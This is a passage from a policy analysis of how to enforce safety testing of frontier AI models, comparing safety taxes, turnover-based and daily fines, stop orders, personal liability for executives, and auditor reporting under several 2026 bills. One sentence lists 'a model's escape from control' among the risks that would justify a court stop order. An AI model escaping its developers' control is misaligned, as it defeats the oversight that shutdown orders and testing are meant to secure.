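Other proposed taxes are less closely tied to safety. A tax on computing power discourages training, and its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Such a tax could increase or reduce safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competition between identical developers and finds that cheaper computing leads to more safety only if extra spending improves safety faster than performance. Under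 that condition, a tax that made computing more expensive would reduce safety.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' shares. A company would owe the same share whether or not it tested its models, so the tax would give it no reason to test. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, argues that control matters more than revenue, and favours a "golden share", which gives a government special powers over a company. The government could use those powers to block a release from inside the company, much as a stop order would. But as a shareholder it would also profit from fast releases, which could make it reluctant to block them.

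### What officials would measure

A safety tax or credit needs someone to decide what counts as safe. Arbel suggests certifying models for properties such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and Narotzki mentions standards from NIST, the US standards agency, or the international body ISO. But Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore earn a safety credit for making its model more powerful.

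Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research. Arbel underestimates how easy abuse could be, because a company need not divert anything if it can relabel work it had already planned.

Tax officials would have to rely on technical auditors to judge whether a test was demanding, just as a regulator would under a mandate, so using the tax system doesn't avoid the hardest part of enforcement.

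### What a tax could do better

The best argument for a tax is that the government can collect it before any harm occurs. For example, a legislature could charge $250 million for every release of a frontier model and refund the money once an independent auditor certifies that the developer ran the required test. Tax officials could easily tell who owed the charge, because a public release is hard to hide. Since the charge would be certain, it would only have to exceed the $200 million gain, whereas a penalty with a 25% chance of being paid would have to exceed $800 million.

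Even a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe would have to pay $250 million upfront. But a developer that stood to gain $5 billion from an early release would pay the charge and lawfully release the model untested. A dishonest auditor could also defeat the scheme.

A developer that has passed a required test has no legal reason to do more, but a tax that falls with measured risk rewards every improvement. Avi-Yonah's 2025 proposal is for an income tax of this kind, which would depend on a program's score on indices of harm such as false statements and copyright infringement. Governments would tax the program's income where its users are, because developers can easily move their servers. But an income tax collects nothing from an unprofitable program, and Anthropic as a whole made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026.

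The third advantage, revenue for safety research, conflicts with the aim of changing conduct. Avi-Yonah points out that an ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because it eliminates the conduct it targets. If ten developers each faced the $250 million charge, the government would keep $2.5 billion if none tested and nothing if all did. A general levy on developers would fund research more reliably.

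### Fines based on turnover or time

Fines set as a percentage of turnover are the simplest way to make a penalty matter to both a $5 billion company and a $50 billion one. The calculations above support this approach, but the GDPR's record shows that a high maximum achieves little if companies can delay payment for years.

The main disadvantage of fines based on turnover is that turnover may have little to do with the gain from a breach. Alphabet's turnover comes largely from advertising, so a fine of 3% could far exceed what the company gained by skipping a test. A fine based on the gain, increased to account for the chance that the company escapes punishment, would fit better, but the regulator would have to estimate how much the company profited from releasing its model sooner.

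Large fines can also deter too much. If a developer can't tell what the law requires, it may delay a useful model to run tests that add little, or stop writing down problems that could later be used against it. OpenAI's dispute over the wording of its own framework suggests this risk is real. The largest fines are therefore easier to justify for clear breaches, such as skipping a named test or lying about its result, than for errors of judgement.

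Daily fines suit breaches that continue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, so the $20 million fine would take about 11% of it. A company ordered to shut down all its models might therefore lose less money by paying the fine than by complying.

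The evidence for daily fines comes mainly from the privacy cases against Google and Meta, where the companies also faced other pressures. Daily fines fall heavily on a company that disputes an order in good faith, because the total grows while a court considers the case. They also do little about a developer that skipped a required test before release, unless the law treats each further day on the market as a breach.

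### Duties that survive the fine, and stop orders

A continuing duty reduces the fine needed. Suppose a developer that gets caught must withdraw the model and run the missed test, which costs it the $200 million it had hoped to gain. The fine then needs to exceed only $600 million instead of $800 million, because the developer has a 25% chance of losing both sums. Emissions trading systems show that such a duty is workable, but not how much it adds to the penalty. The main objection is that a late test can't undo harm the model has already done.

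The evidence from AI is stronger for stop orders, though most of it comes from one case, Anthropic's compliance with the June directive. Recent proposals differ in who could issue such orders. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for an order. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

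Those conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they could make it hard to act against a developer that skips tests, because the government might not be able to show that an untested model is dangerous. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make testing a condition of release and fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government could then penalize a developer for releasing an untested model without first showing that the model is dangerous.

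A mistaken stop order that halted all of Anthropic's sales for 30 days would have cost the company about $5.5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Requiring a test before release avoids interrupting a service that people already use, but a slow testing agency could hold back every new model. Giving the agency a deadline and developers a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

### Personal liability

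A fine on a company costs the people who decide to break the rule very little. If an executive owns $50 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, a $900 million fine reduces the value of those shares by about $30,000. The same executive might gain much more in pay or reputation from releasing a model before a rival.

Delaware's rules on directors provide a legal basis for personal liability, and the threat of criminal penalties may help explain why Anthropic obeyed the export-control directive so fully. Neither shows how much personal liability would increase testing. Insurance often covers directors' liability, as Avi-Yonah notes, so a law might have to forbid companies and insurers from paying on directors' behalf.

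The main objection is that it could punish people for honest mistakes about a poorly understood technology. Safety staff might refuse to approve anything, or leave the job to someone less careful. A narrower rule would require a senior executive to certify that the company had run the tests it promised, and punish only statements the executive knew were false.

### Auditors and computing providers

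With better detection, a much smaller fine can be enough. If reports from outsiders raise the chance of payment from 25% to 75%, the necessary fine falls from $800 million to about $267 million. The tax records and the Gujarat experiment support such reporting only if the people who report don't depend on the company they are checking.

Several American proposals rely on auditors. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required audits twice a year by private bodies certified by a federal AI centre, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours. Audits involve paying auditors' fees and giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. Bova and colleagues also warn, based on their model, against paying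 auditors only for the violations they find.

Computing providers could tell a regulator that a customer had begun an unusually large training run, but not whether it had tested the finished model. Anthropic, for example, has about $895 billion of spending commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with suppliers that include Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it would have a conflict of interest in reporting on it, and developers with their own data centres have no outside supplier to report on them. This kind of reporting has no enforcement record in AI, so the case for it rests on the analogy with banks and employers that report income.

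### Sparing small firms

Testing and audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so strict rules could protect the leading developers from competition. Most proposals address this with a threshold. The June draft would have required audits only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' AI, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

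A revenue threshold misses a well-funded developer that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold it. The framework behind Anthropic's bill includes such a developer, even without revenue, if it builds very large models and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The EU's formula, by contrast, could be too harsh on small companies, because its maximum fine is never below €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined three quarters of it. The Commission can set a much lower fine, but a small developer that can't afford a long legal dispute may still avoid building a covered model.
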